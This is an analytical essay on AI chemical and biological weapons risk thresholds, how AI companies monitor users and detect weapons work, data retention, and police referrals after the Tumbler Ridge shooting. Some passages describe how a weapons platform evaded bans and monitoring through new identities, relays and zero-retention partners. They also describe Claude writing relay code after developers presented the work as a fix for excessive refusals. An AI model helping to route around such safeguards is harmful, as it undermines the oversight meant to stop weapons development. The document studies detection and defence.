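### Anthropic's two thresholds

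AI companies have to choose their safeguards without waiting for better trials. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, Anthropic judges each new model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which could be far more destructive and take rare expertise to develop.

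Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, but mostly as a precaution. In the planning trial, the company set the cutoff for stronger safeguards at an uplift of 2.8 times. Opus 4 fell short of that, but Anthropic added the safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger. It has since required them for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. Anthropic (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 in the same category in September because it is broadly as capable as those earlier models. The company says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold.

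Anthropic's judgements about CB-2 are more contentious, partly because the wording has changed. The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people who might develop a new weapon. Constantin reports that it now covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change.

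In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which sounds very much like the old definition of CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out the other ways it could help. The new definition is usefully more specific, since almost any good research tool could "significantly help" a team. But a model below CB-2 may still give experts significant help.

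Anthropic based its assessment of Opus 5.5 mainly on experts' attempts to use it for this kind of work. The model had trouble producing new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the field didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce experts.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often described its ideas as more original than they were.

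Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, but the study had no comparison group to test this. In the laboratory trial, people's opinions of how much a model would help rose if they worked without one and fell if they worked with one, so such opinions are weak evidence that a model helped.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't cross CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to say it did. He also doubts that these exercises would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. As a partial remedy, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds to track which obstacles a model has begun to remove. Anthropic already acts before a model reaches CB-2. It gave Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 the wider biology safeguards despite judging both to be below that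 threshold.

The risk a model poses depends on both what it can do and who can use it without safeguards. In August, Anthropic revised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk its models had posed in February, raising it from "very low" to "low" after finding that its classifiers had been off for contractors. The models were no more capable than Anthropic had thought in February, but more people could have used them without the classifiers.

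### Is practical skill still the obstacle?

People who doubt that models change much usually point to tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to put into words. A novice may read a correct instruction and still not know what a healthy sample looks like. YouTube was popular in the trial, which supports this view, since people seem to have needed to watch someone do the work. Boko Haram fighters had the same trouble outside a laboratory when eighteen of them died practising a motorcycle jump they had asked an AI about. An attacker also has to get materials and equipment, and keep the work secret for months.

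Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, which shows that a determined person can sometimes master difficult practical work. He did this years before modern chatbots existed, so his case is evidence that the barrier was lower than people thought, but not that AI lowered it. We also can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

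Anthropic's 2025 essay argues more directly that models provide uplift. The internet is full of contradictory advice, and a capable model, unlike a website, can answer questions when something goes wrong halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. Cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have also made materials less of an obstacle. In 2024, the company ran a laboratory pilot with eight people. The pilot found no uplift, but even participants without a model did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might matter less than many had thought. However, the tasks were fairly basic, and eight people are too few to settle the question.

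The larger trial suggests that both sides are treating several different obstacles as one. Experts had expected the easiest core task to be difficult because it depends on skills that people normally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. On the task where the models often recommended the wrong materials, part of the difficulty was getting accurate information, which better models can fix. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore show more uplift on that task, while results on a task that depends on steady hands and a trained eye might hardly change.

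Models may also help people persist. In the trial, participants with models were more likely to start a task and tended to get further before they gave up. A model will answer a beginner's questions every day for months, whereas a human expert might lose patience or become suspicious. As with covert buying, using a model could also make a plan easier to keep secret, because fewer people need to know about it. But neighbours could still notice a laboratory, and a supplier would still see an order for DNA.

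The direct evidence on novices currently favours the sceptics, because the only large laboratory trial found no significant uplift. But that result doesn't justify much confidence about 2026 models, which are better at the kind of work the 2025 models got wrong.

### Who gains most, and with which weapons

Complete beginners have the most to learn from a model, but they struggle to learn it because they can't tell good answers from bad ones or think of the right follow-up questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more. Experts in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The laboratory trial found no sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more, but it was unlikely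 to find one because it excluded anyone with real laboratory training.

A success rate is a poor measure of uplift for experts. If a state laboratory would succeed anyway, a model adds almost nothing to its chance of success but might save it a year. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes, and argues that frontier models could speed these up. For such programmes, researchers would need to measure the time, cost and number of specialists required.

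How much a model helps also depends on the kind of weapon. An attack with a gun or a vehicle takes few steps, and information about it is easy to find, so a model adds little to the attacker's chance of success. It may help more with conventional weapons that depend on software, because it can write the code. Even then, the code has to work in a physical object, as the cell in Yemen found when its rocket test failed.

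A biological weapon requires many difficult steps, and a novice's chance of completing all of them is close to zero. Models could remove some of the obstacles that involve knowledge. Anthropic thinks models could help less with radiological and nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is access to materials. It also ranks chemical weapons below biological ones, because an attacker would probably need many separate chemical attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give the authorities more chances to intervene.

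A small increase in an attacker's chance of success can matter a lot if the weapon is destructive enough. The expected number of extra deaths is the number of attempts, times the increase in the chance of success, times the deaths from each success. If 1,000 people attempt conventional attacks, a model raises their chance of success by five percentage points, and each success kills three people, the model adds 150 deaths on average. If only ten people attempt a biological attack and the model raises their chance by a tenth of a percentage point, but each success kills a million people, it adds 10,000.

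That average combines a roughly 99% chance that the model makes no difference with a 1% chance of a catastrophe. All these figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. A trial with 153 people is too small to detect or rule out an increase of a tenth of a percentage point.

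## How are attempts detected, and what can the patterns reveal?

An AI company can look for attackers among its users without knowing how much its model would help them. In account-level monitoring, software searches a user's activity across days and conversations, often after the model has replied, and people read what it finds. Anthropic's February risk report lists this "offline monitoring" and the work of its threat investigators as separate layers alongside the classifiers.

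### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists tools that raise automated flags, including classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files by their digital fingerprints. Users and outsiders can also report content, according to OpenAI's moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. Anthropic found all four of its weapons-development cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons work, but it doesn't say what prompted those investigations.

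At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. A few cases that suggest serious harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI may also close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though the user can appeal.

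Sometimes a single message is enough to prompt a police report. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes a case in which Anthropic's systems flagged a diary entry and a human reviewer judged it a credible threat. The reviewer reported it to the police, and deputies detained the woman at her home. She is charged with making a written threat of violence.

Investigations of weapons programmes take longer because their members rarely threaten anyone. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's investigators kept working after its classifier had blocked the grant application. They traced the request to the platform behind it and to accounts the platform's developers used for their own work. They banned all the accounts they had connected to the platform, and told the other affected AI companies and government authorities what they had found.

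The operator returned within days of the ban, which showed how little a ban can achieve but also gave the investigators more activity to study. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude had written much of the code that sent sensitive requests to other models, because the developers presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals. A ban ends the company's view of a user along with the user's access, so investigators may learn more from users who return than from those who don't.

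Working out who is behind an account is harder than closing it. Investigators can compare what a user writes with the account's technical records and with information from outside the AI company. The user who designed the torpedo-interception system claimed to work for a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic concluded from the work that the user was probably associated with a Chinese manufacturer hoping to supply China's navy, but it couldn't name the organisation.

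### Warning other companies

A banned user can open an account with another provider the same day. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies taking part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring or testing their models.

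Under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members share information about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, and about threats, which the forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. They also share findings about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to help with CBRN weapons.

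A lone person planning a shooting doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. They may not have used a jailbreak or attacked a model, and the help they wanted may be too simple to count as a dangerous capability. If one company bans this person, it has no obvious reason under the agreement to warn the others. Companies can still warn each other outside the agreement, and Anthropic says it told its counterparts when it found weapons developers working across several platforms.

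A good argument for keeping the agreement narrow is that competitors who routinely shared the names of suspicious customers would be running a private blacklist. If one company wrongly flagged someone, that person could lose access to every major chatbot and might not know whom to ask for a correction. Sharing a new jailbreak or a description of how a relay operates carries much less of that risk.

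The Frontier Model Forum says that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this has led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures. Several developers whose models appear in the known cases, including SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, aren't members. In February 2026, the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies and to set up channels with governments as needed.

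The forum also wants to keep this kind of sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. It argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty or a penalty. Its members have an interest in this argument because they would be subject to such duties. The argument is still reasonable for near-misses, which outsiders may never hear about unless a company volunteers them.

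### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, and one in a million is planning an attack. The detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff then review the alarms independently, keeping 90% of the true ones and 0.1% of the false ones.

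| Stage | People planning an attack | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,080 | About 1.2 million |
| Still flagged after the second review | 972 | About 1,200 |

After the first stage, only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. After the second, about 45% are correct, so more than half of the people still flagged are innocent. The two stages together miss 228 planners, including 108 whom the detector flagged but the reviewers dismissed.

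The second review is also a lot of work. If each flag took ten minutes to read, 1.2 million flags would take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. A company might therefore have another model do much of the reading.

The improvement also depends on the second review being independent of the first. Reviewers who look only at the sentence the detector flagged will often make the same mistake. If they kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, about 120,000 innocent people would remain flagged, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Reviewers need new information, such as the account's history or the rest of the conversation, which may show that a violent paragraph was written for a novel.

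Nobody knows the real number of planners, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one user in ten million were planning an attack, the same two reviews would leave about 97 planners and 1,200 innocent people. A company that tested its system on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations would miss this problem, because dangerous conversations are a far smaller share of real traffic.

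Weak evidence can still justify a mild response. A company can reasonably have someone read a conversation when the chance of a real threat is one in 1,100, but it would need much stronger evidence to ban the user, and even stronger evidence to call the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a milder measure that OpenAI announced in October, under which ChatGPT would share potentially dangerous information more cautiously with people whose recent chats showed warning signs of violence. If the warning signs are misleading, the user gets a less detailed answer but keeps the account.

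It is hard to tell from published figures how often companies get these decisions wrong. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of appeals it processes. Those totals cover all violations of its usage policy, so readers can't use them to work out its error rate for suspected weapons work. Appeal counts are also an imperfect measure of error, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and some appeals come from users who broke the rules.

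### Thirty days of state-linked research

A company is more likely to find worrying activity if it searches a smaller group in which such activity is more common. Anthropic did this by examining 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. In the dual-use cases it has seen, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

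If "most" means more than half, at most 17 of the 35 had notable dual-use potential. Even three or four would be a far higher proportion than you'd expect among chatbot users in general. But dual-use potential doesn't show that anyone intended to make a weapon.

The sweep suggests that scientists at such institutions mostly use Claude for the same things as scientists elsewhere. A reader who saw only the five published biology cases might think these scientists use it mainly for alarming work, because Anthropic chose those cases for being notable.

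Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts or institutions were involved, how it connected them, or how many of the 35 efforts worried it. Its investigators would have missed work that reached Claude with no visible connection to an institution. One month of data can't show whether such research is becoming more common. Anthropic could find out by repeating the sweep with the same method, and could publish the count each time.

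Searching by institution also put scientists doing ordinary work under scrutiny because of where they worked, and a private company decided which institutions counted as adversarial. Such a search is easier to defend if it leads only to a closer look at the research than if it leads directly to bans.

### What patterns can reveal

One question about a past shooting reveals very little, since students, journalists and frightened parents ask about the same events. A series of conversations can show whether a user's interest stays general or narrows to what that user could do.

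However, it is easy to misread where a person's questions are heading. The Florida State messages look like a progression in hindsight, but other people whose questions escalate may lose interest or change their minds. A system that tracked only escalation would keep flagging people long after they had moved on.

Patterns in how people use AI are a less reliable guide to their skill than they used to be, because a model can supply some of the skill. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether someone used a chat window or a programming tool didn't indicate how dangerous they were either. The stage of the attack at which they used AI was often a better indicator.

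A polished technical document probably doesn't prove expertise in weapons cases either, though the study covered only cyberattacks. The person may have written it or may have just asked an AI for it. What they do next is better evidence of their skill, because an expert is more likely to notice a mistake in the model's answer, while a novice may accept it and build on it.

Links between accounts can show that one person controls several seemingly unrelated accounts, or that what looks like one customer is actually several people. Anthropic found that an Iranian user building surveillance malware had spread the work across accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single member. Activity on one account can also reveal a much larger operation. According to CyberScoop, a single ChatGPT user uploaded reports on a campaign to silence Chinese dissidents. From those reports, OpenAI concluded that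 the campaign involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts.

Linking accounts can also mislead investigators. Most of the Russian drone team's accounts had nothing to do with weapons, so counting every linked account as part of the project would have greatly overestimated its size.

People's questions also reveal what they want and what they don't yet know, which is useful to anyone studying a foreign weapons programme. One user in China, who claimed to lead a three-person defence intelligence team, asked Claude about high-power microwave weapons, including one whose existence had become public only days earlier. The user wanted to find ways to counter that weapon, compare it with Chinese systems and brief senior officials. Anthropic could therefore see which foreign weapon interested the team and which facts about it the team lacked.

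The user who wrote software for suppressing air defences also revealed a priority by changing the program's default scenario to Taiwan partway through the project. Anthropic counted how often that user mentioned particular military systems, but it warns that such counts show what a person focused on, not what they achieved. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally gathered this kind of information from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company may now see some of it while the engineers are still working.

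A company can also learn where its safeguards are weak from attempts to get around them. If many unrelated people succeed in the same way, the company has found something to repair. If people give up and go elsewhere, the safeguard has probably worked, but they may succeed with another model, and the company may see only that the attempts have stopped. In a case that didn't involve weapons, employees of a Chinese AI company gave up on one well-guarded model and switched to others that they thought had weaker safeguards.

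### Who keeps the conversations?

Investigators can look for a pattern only if someone has kept the messages. Many businesses have had zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's replies after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they handle other people's secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says that it never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans.

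In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and replies for 30 days on every platform because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

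Many business customers found this hard to accept. In August, OpenAI announced an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's own systems or in storage that only the customer can unlock. When it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of the alert but can't read the messages. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

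Anthropic then designed something similar with more than 100 customers, including large banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and that alerts go directly to their own staff to investigate. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers can use the publicly available Fable models with zero retention until this is ready. The classifiers still check their traffic, but Anthropic introduced retention because checking each exchange separately wasn't enough, so it has accepted a gap in its monitoring during the transition.

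Both designs protect privacy by changing who does the second review. Unless the customer chooses to share more, OpenAI has to decide whether to act using only a category and a severity rating, which makes it harder to clear an innocent user. Under Anthropic's system, the customer's security team can read everything. This should work well when the danger is a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because a customer such as a bank wants to find those as much as Anthropic does.

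It would work badly if the customer were the problem, or didn't know who its own users were. The chikungunya platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and after the bans its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing eligible customers carefully. But some of them will be allowed to extend zero retention to their own business customers, and Anthropic will then also depend on their checks.

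Thirty days is also short compared with many weapons projects, so a team that works slowly may never have enough activity in the stored period to reveal a pattern. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but it would create a large collection of private conversations that thieves could steal and courts could demand. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* points out that conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer have.

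People confide in chatbots partly because they think nobody else is listening. If they expect someone to review their conversations, some who are angry or frightened may stop talking about their feelings, including some whom a calm reply would have helped. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. A company could reduce it by explaining plainly when a person might read a conversation, without revealing what gets one flagged.

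### What lies outside a provider's view

Retention doesn't help with conversations that never reach the provider, such as those with a model on the user's own computer. The provider also usually can't see what the same person asks other companies' models, so a project divided between two providers may look harmless to both. Even a complete record doesn't show what happened offline unless the user mentions it. Anthropic learned of the apparent failure of the rocket test in Yemen because the team came back to ask what went wrong.

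Relays usually hide users from a model's provider, but they can also expose people to a provider whose model they never chose to use. Anthropic says that the Chinese company DeepSeek passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Some of these requests came from a technician working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and they contained working passwords for a government database. Many of the other customers had presumably done nothing wrong, yet Anthropic could read messages they had sent under DeepSeek's privacy policy.

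### The attempts nobody caught

Every case a company publishes involves someone who left enough traces for investigators to find, as the Moscow procurement manager did in his briefings. More careful buyers may still be using the service, and their absence from the published cases doesn't show that they are rare.

When an attack comes to light in some other way, investigators can test detection by checking whether the company had already noticed the attacker. The results differ in the few known cases. OpenAI identified the Florida State account only after it learned of the shooting. Before the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, its safety team had already flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence, so any failure there came after detection.

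GAO's covert test is another check on detection, because each of the four platforms certainly had a tester to find. No company stopped its tester in time, but each test took less than 12 hours, which gave account-level monitoring very little activity to analyze. Monitoring would be tested more fairly if the testers behaved like a slow, hesitant planner for several weeks.

Researchers could estimate the number of missed attempts with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 60 plotters in a year. Police use tips from families and other sources unconnected with the company to find 40 plotters who used the same chatbot, and ten of them are also on the company's list. The monitoring therefore found a quarter of the plotters known to the police. If it found a quarter of all plotters who used the chatbot, there were about 240 in total. The two lists contain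 90 different people, so about 150 escaped both.

These numbers are also invented. The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. But careless people are probably easier for both the company and the police to find. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate of missed plotters too low, so the true number could be higher than 150.

No company has published the figures needed to estimate how many attackers it misses. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for judging that number, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. If these include how many of the people it referred were already known to the police, and how many attackers it learned about only after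 their attacks, outsiders could start to make that estimate.

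## When should an AI company go to the police?

More than 200 referrals in three months is a steep rise from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI was typically making about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. At the new rate it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many. Between the summer of 2025 and the newer count, a user whom OpenAI had banned but not reported killed eight people. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome, so outsiders can't tell how many of the new referrals concerned a real danger.

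### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that about a dozen employees debated calling the police. Some thought the messages could be a sign of real violence. The company banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

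The parties now dispute how OpenAI reached that decision. British Columbia alleges that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders rejected it. Other plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies those claims.

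On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed two family members at home. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the shooter then killed a teaching assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school, and died of a self-inflicted wound. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once the shooter's name was public, it found a second ChatGPT account that its system for recognising banned users had missed, and gave that to the police too.

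The police had already been in contact with the shooter several times and had apprehended the shooter under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. But before the shooting, nobody had combined what the police knew about the mental health crises with what OpenAI knew about the violent messages.

### The threshold and how it changed

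At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It says it found no credible or imminent planning in the June 2025 messages.

The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so the requirement that a risk be imminent would have been hard to meet whatever the messages contained. That test makes sense for deciding whether officers should go to someone's door tonight, but it is poorly suited to violence that takes months to develop. A company that bans a possible attacker and tells nobody also loses sight of them, so it is relying on them to give up or on recognising them when they return.

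On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because someone can be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated detectors were. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to police under the new criteria.

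That statement is plausible but hard to test, because everyone who rereads the account now knows what happened afterward. OpenAI could test the criteria better by giving old cases to reviewers who don't know which users later became violent, and counting how many harmless users they would also refer to the police.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in use by early February, OpenAI could have applied them to recently banned accounts and might have reported this one in time. The letter gives no date for the change and doesn't mention any such review. When a company lowers its threshold, it would be sensible to review the cases that narrowly missed the old one.

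OpenAI's April 2026 policy still describes the standard as an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The main change is in the evidence that can meet it. The policy also says that OpenAI notifies the police in such cases, while an earlier post quoted by CP24 said only that it "may" refer them. It is still unclear whether OpenAI would report someone with a believable plan to harm others next year.

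Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised that April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

### Two other teenagers

Staff from several OpenAI departments met in the summer of 2025 to review about ten cases and agree on criteria for notifying the authorities. Mint reports that the investigators wanted to notify them far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy, a view Altman had reportedly also expressed.

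OpenAI told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. Employees also debated whether to report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting people at his own school, in sessions that lasted hours. He had uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since.

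As described, the Texas case looks more alarming than the Tumbler Ridge one because it involved a real school and a gun, but so far only the Tumbler Ridge user is known to have attacked anyone. A single outcome is weak evidence about where the threshold for going to the police should be. The outcomes of these two cases don't prove that it was right not to report the Texas teenager, or that the police should visit everyone who writes about gun violence. To judge the threshold, researchers would need to know what happened to all the users who fell just above and just below it.

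Explicit threats are easier to deal with because the words themselves can be a crime. The diary entry that Anthropic reported in Florida led to a charge of making a written threat. Someone who invents a violent scene may have committed no crime, and the police may have little they can lawfully do except talk to them.

### The case for reporting sooner

The known attackers mostly asked scattered questions or wrote about violence in general, so a company that waits for a user to name a target, a method and a date before going to the police will miss many of them.

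The police may also know things that a company can't check, such as whether somebody owns a gun, whether a school has complained or whether officers have been to the house before. OpenAI didn't have to be sure about the Tumbler Ridge user for its information to be useful, because the police could have combined it with what they already knew. This is the best argument for a lower threshold. It also suggests that a referral needn't always lead to a visit from officers, since an analyst could first compare the report with police records and decide whether one is needed. That would intrude less on the person's privacy than a visit, though someone who had done nothing wrong might still end up in a police file.

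*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." It could have, but police had already apprehended the attacker more than once, and those contacts hadn't prevented the attack. The messages might have led police to ask about guns or arrange closer supervision. Whether that would have been enough depends on what they would have found and what the law would have let them do, and nobody has yet established either in public.

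Another reason to lower the threshold is that a company's own interests can discourage it from making referrals. A referral can reveal embarrassing replies by its chatbot and may worry customers who thought their conversations were private. If the allegations about the global affairs team are true, people responsible for OpenAI's political relations had a say in a safety decision. A company can reduce the influence of these interests by leaving referral decisions to investigators and outside experts, and by recording the reasons whenever a manager overrules them.

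### The case for holding back

Most people a detector flags are harmless, even those still flagged after a second review, so a lower threshold for going to the police would mainly mean reporting more innocent people. OpenAI's staff worried that officers turning up unannounced would distress a young person and their family. In some places a visit can cause more serious harm, particularly if the person is in a mental health crisis or the officers expect to find a gun.

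A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the likelihood of an attack matters. If one referred user in 100 would otherwise kill three people, and a visit stops a third of such attacks, then 100 visits save one life on average. If only one in 10,000 would attack, it takes 10,000 visits to save a life. If one visit in 10,000 also led to a death, the referrals would then cause as many deaths as they prevented. To break even, the chance that a referred user would attack must equal the risk of death from each visit, divided by the number of lives that a visit to a real attacker saves on average. Distress and lost privacy would justify a higher threshold, while better-trained officers would justify a lower one.

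The right threshold for going to the police may differ from country to country, because some police forces treat political dissent as terrorism. Under its policy on official requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) accepts only legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, except in emergencies where someone could die or be seriously injured. A rule requiring companies to report every suspicion to the local police would remove this discretion in the countries where users most need it.

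Fear of a police visit could also stop people from talking about violent thoughts that frighten them, probably more than knowing that someone may review their chats. This may be the largest harm, because it affects people who would never have met any threshold for a report. Companies could limit it by distinguishing a fear of committing violence from an intention to commit it. Someone who writes that they are afraid of hurting their brother, and asks how to get help, is doing what a clinician would want.

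Others will move to a service that doesn't monitor them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, similarly told CNA (*Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*) that Canada's planned rules to protect children online would push them to "riskier, smaller platforms". A careful planner could also run an open-weight model at home. But this objection is weaker for the people OpenAI is most likely to refer. The Tumbler Ridge user came back to ChatGPT after a ban, and many lonely or angry people will probably stay with the chatbot they know.

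### Steps short of the police

OpenAI has been adding measures that come before a referral. Bot Mutiny lists several from the company's October announcement. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the person's account if this happens several times. Since July, it has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. In April, it planned a feature that would let adults name a trusted person to contact if they might need support.

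Steps short of calling the police, such as ending a chat or warning the family, do less damage when the company is wrong, so it can take them on weaker evidence. But they could fail in the cases that matter most. Ending a chat may calm someone down, or it may convince an isolated person that nobody will listen. Warning the family depends on the family being safe and able to act, and in Tumbler Ridge the first people to die were the shooter's mother and half-brother.

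### What therapists have to do

Therapists have faced this problem for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. About two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The state later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other American states have their own versions of the rule, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

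The comparison is partly apt. In both situations, a person confides something dangerous, and the listener may be the only one who could pass it on. Tarasoff's case also shows that calling the police may not be enough, since she died even though the psychologist had called them.

A therapist, though, has met the patient and knows something of their history. The therapist can ask what a remark meant, see the patient again next week or change the treatment. OpenAI's reviewers had the user's messages, and British Columbia says the company also held the user's name, email address and approximate location. But the reviewers could hardly have examined the user, and the messages may not have named anyone to protect.

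Scale makes a bigger difference. If therapists wrongly report one patient in 10,000, a therapist who treats 1,000 people over a career has about a 10% chance of ever making that mistake. With the same error rate, a chatbot company with a billion users would wrongly report 100,000 people. A reporting standard that people tolerate in a profession could therefore be unacceptable for a single company, even if its reviewers were just as careful.

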